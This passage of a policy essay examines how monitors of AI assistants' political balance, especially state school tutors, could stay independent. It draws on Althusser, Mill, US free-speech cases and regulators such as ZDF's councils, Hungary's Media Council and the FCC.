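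American law covers much less. A 2018 California law bans using a bot that pretends to be human to mislead people and influence their votes, so it doesn't affect an assistant that is openly a machine. California's 2025 law on advanced models concerns catastrophes, which it defines by deaths, injuries or at least a billion dollars of damage. Texas bans building or using AI systems to incite self-harm, violence or crime, and requires state agencies to tell people when they're dealing with AI. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2023 and again in 2025, would ban deceptive AI-generated images, audio and video of federal candidates, but it wouldn't apply to a chatbot's written answers.

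The federal procurement order doesn't apply to a school district's contract. In December 2025 President Trump signed another order, aimed at state AI laws. It told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law overrides a state law that requires an AI model to alter its "truthful outputs". A federal agency may therefore have to consider which answers are truthful, which is the kind of power that worries critics of monitoring.

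### The monitor as part of the state

Althusser would have expected any official monitor to serve the existing order. A regulator that fines companies belongs to what he called the repressive state apparatus. If it also decides which answers are balanced, it does ideological work as well. Its officials went to the schools he described, where they probably learned which opinions count as reasonable. They would find bias wherever an assistant departed from those opinions.

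Suppose a pupil asks why rents are high. One assistant answers that landlords own too much of the housing, and another that the city has built too few homes. An auditor may mark the first answer as political and the second as economics, although some people dispute each explanation. The auditor could do this without orders from anyone. Althusser thought sincere teachers made the school more effective, and by the same reasoning a conscientious auditor would make the ruling ideology look more neutral.

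This argument also applies to the companies that make assistants, and to the universities and newspapers that might criticise them, because they all belong to the society Althusser described. It therefore doesn't show that nobody should monitor assistants. Leaving the companies alone would let them decide what balance means. Althusser also allowed for conflict inside state institutions, so his theory doesn't rule out a regulator that sometimes acts against powerful interests. Assistants express several competing outlooks, so an official who wanted to enforce the ruling ideology would first have to choose one.

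The argument is much stronger for schools, where it doesn't depend on a theory of class. When a ministry buys an AI tutor, writes its instructions and sets the curriculum, any monitor that answers to the same government has an ordinary conflict of interest. El Salvador is an extreme case. In 2021 the president's party used its legislative majority to replace the judges of the constitutional court. An official there probably wouldn't report that the national tutor flatters the president. Schools ranked first among the channels, so the state is least independent where monitoring matters most.

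### The liberal version

John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion about schools more than a century before Althusser. In *On Liberty* (1859) he called state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He thought the mould would be whatever pleased the dominant power in the government, whether a monarch, a priesthood, an aristocracy or the majority. He wanted the state to require education and pay for poor children's schooling, but mostly to leave the teaching to others.

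Mill's reasons differ from Althusser's. He argued that officials who suppress an opinion assume they can't be wrong, and that people correct their mistakes by hearing opponents argue. Althusser had less faith in argument, because he thought both sides usually take the same things for granted. A follower of Althusser therefore doubts that the discussion was ever free, even when the state kept out of it as liberal critics want.

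American courts have turned the liberal view into law. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance "its own vision of ideological balance". A chatbot's answers may not count as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to assume that they do, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. But users also have a right to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign mail that officials considered communist propaganda only if the addressee asked for it. A rule that made assistants hide articles from outlets the government had listed as sources of propaganda could face the same objection.

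Rules that require balance can also silence people. From 1949 to 1987 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters, required them to present contrasting views on controversial issues. In the 1960s, Democratic Party operatives organised complaints against conservative radio programmes under this rule, hoping that stations would drop the programmes to avoid the expense of giving airtime to replies.

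AI companies have already faced this kind of pressure. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a test in which some chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive business practices and demanded internal records. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly refused to give a ranking. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and a company that wants to avoid such letters may train its assistant to give opinions that please the officials who can send them.

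Free-speech law protects companies better than it protects pupils. An American public school can generally choose its own curriculum because the courts treat much of it as the government's own speech. *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) bars schools from forcing pupils to salute the flag, but it offers little protection to a pupil whose AI tutor leaves something out. The legal objection to monitoring is therefore strongest for consumer apps and weakest for school assistants, where the monitor would be checking the state's own product.

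### Checking process instead of opinions

A monitor could avoid judging opinions by checking only whether companies and schools disclose what they should. It would leave others to decide whether an AI assistant's answer is fair.

The European Commission followed roughly this approach when it fined X €120 million in December 2025. It objected to misleading verification badges, a poor public record of advertisements and barriers to researchers seeking public data. It didn't punish X for any opinion or order X to remove one. American officials still called the fine an attack on free speech, so the approach won't satisfy every critic.

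Disclosure rules can also involve contested judgements. A California law required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that this requirement probably forced companies to speak on controversial subjects, and the next year California agreed not to enforce that part of the law. A monitor would be safer asking for existing documents, such as a system prompt, than asking a company to define extremism.

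Audits can't avoid content altogether, but Mill suggested a way to limit the monitor's role. He wanted public examinations on politics and religion to test whether pupils knew which opinions people hold and on what grounds, without asking which opinions are true. An auditor could apply the same rule to an assistant by checking, for the question about rents, whether its answer mentions ownership, planning rules and interest rates, and whether it states each argument in a form supporters would accept.

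Somebody still has to decide which arguments belong on the list, and an argument that hardly anyone makes will be left out. This is a milder form of Althusser's objection. Applying Mill's rule to settled facts would also be a mistake. An answer about the Soviet annexation of Estonia needs to include the ultimatum and the troops, even if someone disputes them.

### How monitors keep or lose their independence

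Public broadcasters have faced these problems for decades. In 2009, politicians on the administrative board of the German broadcaster ZDF blocked a new contract for its editor-in-chief. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that politicians and others close to the state could hold no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies, down from about 44%. An expert commission, rather than the government, calculates how much money the public broadcasters need. When one German state blocked an increase in the licence fee in 2020, the court imposed the increase the following year.

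Most of the remaining seats on ZDF's television council go to churches, trade unions, employers, sports associations and similar groups. These groups, which a liberal would call a fair cross-section of society, resemble Althusser's list of ideological state apparatuses. The German system seems good at stopping one party from taking over a broadcaster, but the groups on the council may still share assumptions.

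How a monitor's members are appointed matters more than how secure their posts are, because long terms protect whoever gets the job. Members of Hungary's Media Council got nine-year terms in 2010, which should have freed them from political pressure, but the governing party had nominated all of them. In 2020 the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a radio station critical of the government, and the station went off the air in February 2021.

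Electoral commissions are also vulnerable to political control through appointments. In March 2023, India's Supreme Court put the chief justice on the panel that selects election commissioners, alongside the prime minister and the leader of the opposition. That December, parliament replaced the chief justice with a minister chosen by the prime minister, giving the government two of the three votes. A legislature can usually change a monitor it created, unless a constitution or a court prevents it.

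A monitor with no power to change answers is less dangerous, but only if it has no other power over the company. In September 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and ABC suspended Kimmel's programme within hours. The FCC hadn't issued any order, but ABC's own stations and its affiliates needed FCC licences. Three months later Carr told senators that the FCC wasn't formally independent, and the FCC removed the word "independent" from its description on its website. A monitor of AI assistants should therefore be separate from any agency that licenses AI companies, buys from them or fines them.

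Even a body that only publishes statistics can anger a government. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. The bureau publishes its methods in detail, so outside economists could explain the figures and would have had a good chance of noticing tampering. An AI monitor could protect itself similarly by publishing its questions, the full answers and its scoring rules, at least after each round of testing.

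The monitor would still need the power to demand documents, because companies and ministries won't always volunteer them. It would also need somewhere to report clear factual errors. If an assistant gives the wrong voting deadline, election officials can ask the company to correct it without anyone ruling on an opinion.

### Several monitors with different backers

Outside researchers are the best safeguard against a captured monitor, if they can get the data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation, is using its rights under the Digital Services Act to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites. Badouard describes French and European regulators recruiting experts in data analysis to develop new ways of auditing chatbots. Researchers and regulators can check each other's work by testing the same assistant.

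Governments can put pressure on outside researchers too. In December 2025 the United States barred five Europeans from entering, including the leaders of three organisations that track or oppose online hate and disinformation. It accused them of pushing American platforms to censor Americans. In May 2025 El Salvador passed a law that taxes foreign funding at 30% for organisations it classes as foreign agents. A local group that relied on a foreign grant to audit the country's AI tutor could lose almost a third of the grant.

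Several monitors are most useful when they have different reasons to find fault. A trade union, an employers' association, a church and an opposition party could each score the same answers from a school's assistant. If all four objected to an answer about strikes, the ministry would struggle to dismiss them as partisan. If only the union objected, readers could see the answer and decide for themselves. The richest group could still pay for the most tests, so a public fund or a university should collect the answers and give everyone the same copy.

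This arrangement answers Mill better than it answers Althusser. One official would find it hard to impose an opinion, but the union and the employers might both overlook an assumption they share. Including a few people from outside the usual institutions, such as tenants, recent immigrants or members of workers' cooperatives, might expose some shared assumptions, though nobody can be sure of finding them all.

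Much of the monitoring of school assistants could start without a new agency. A ministry could publish its contract, the tutor's system prompt and each later change with its date. Teachers, parents and opposition politicians already read textbooks and complain about them, and they could do the same with the system prompt.
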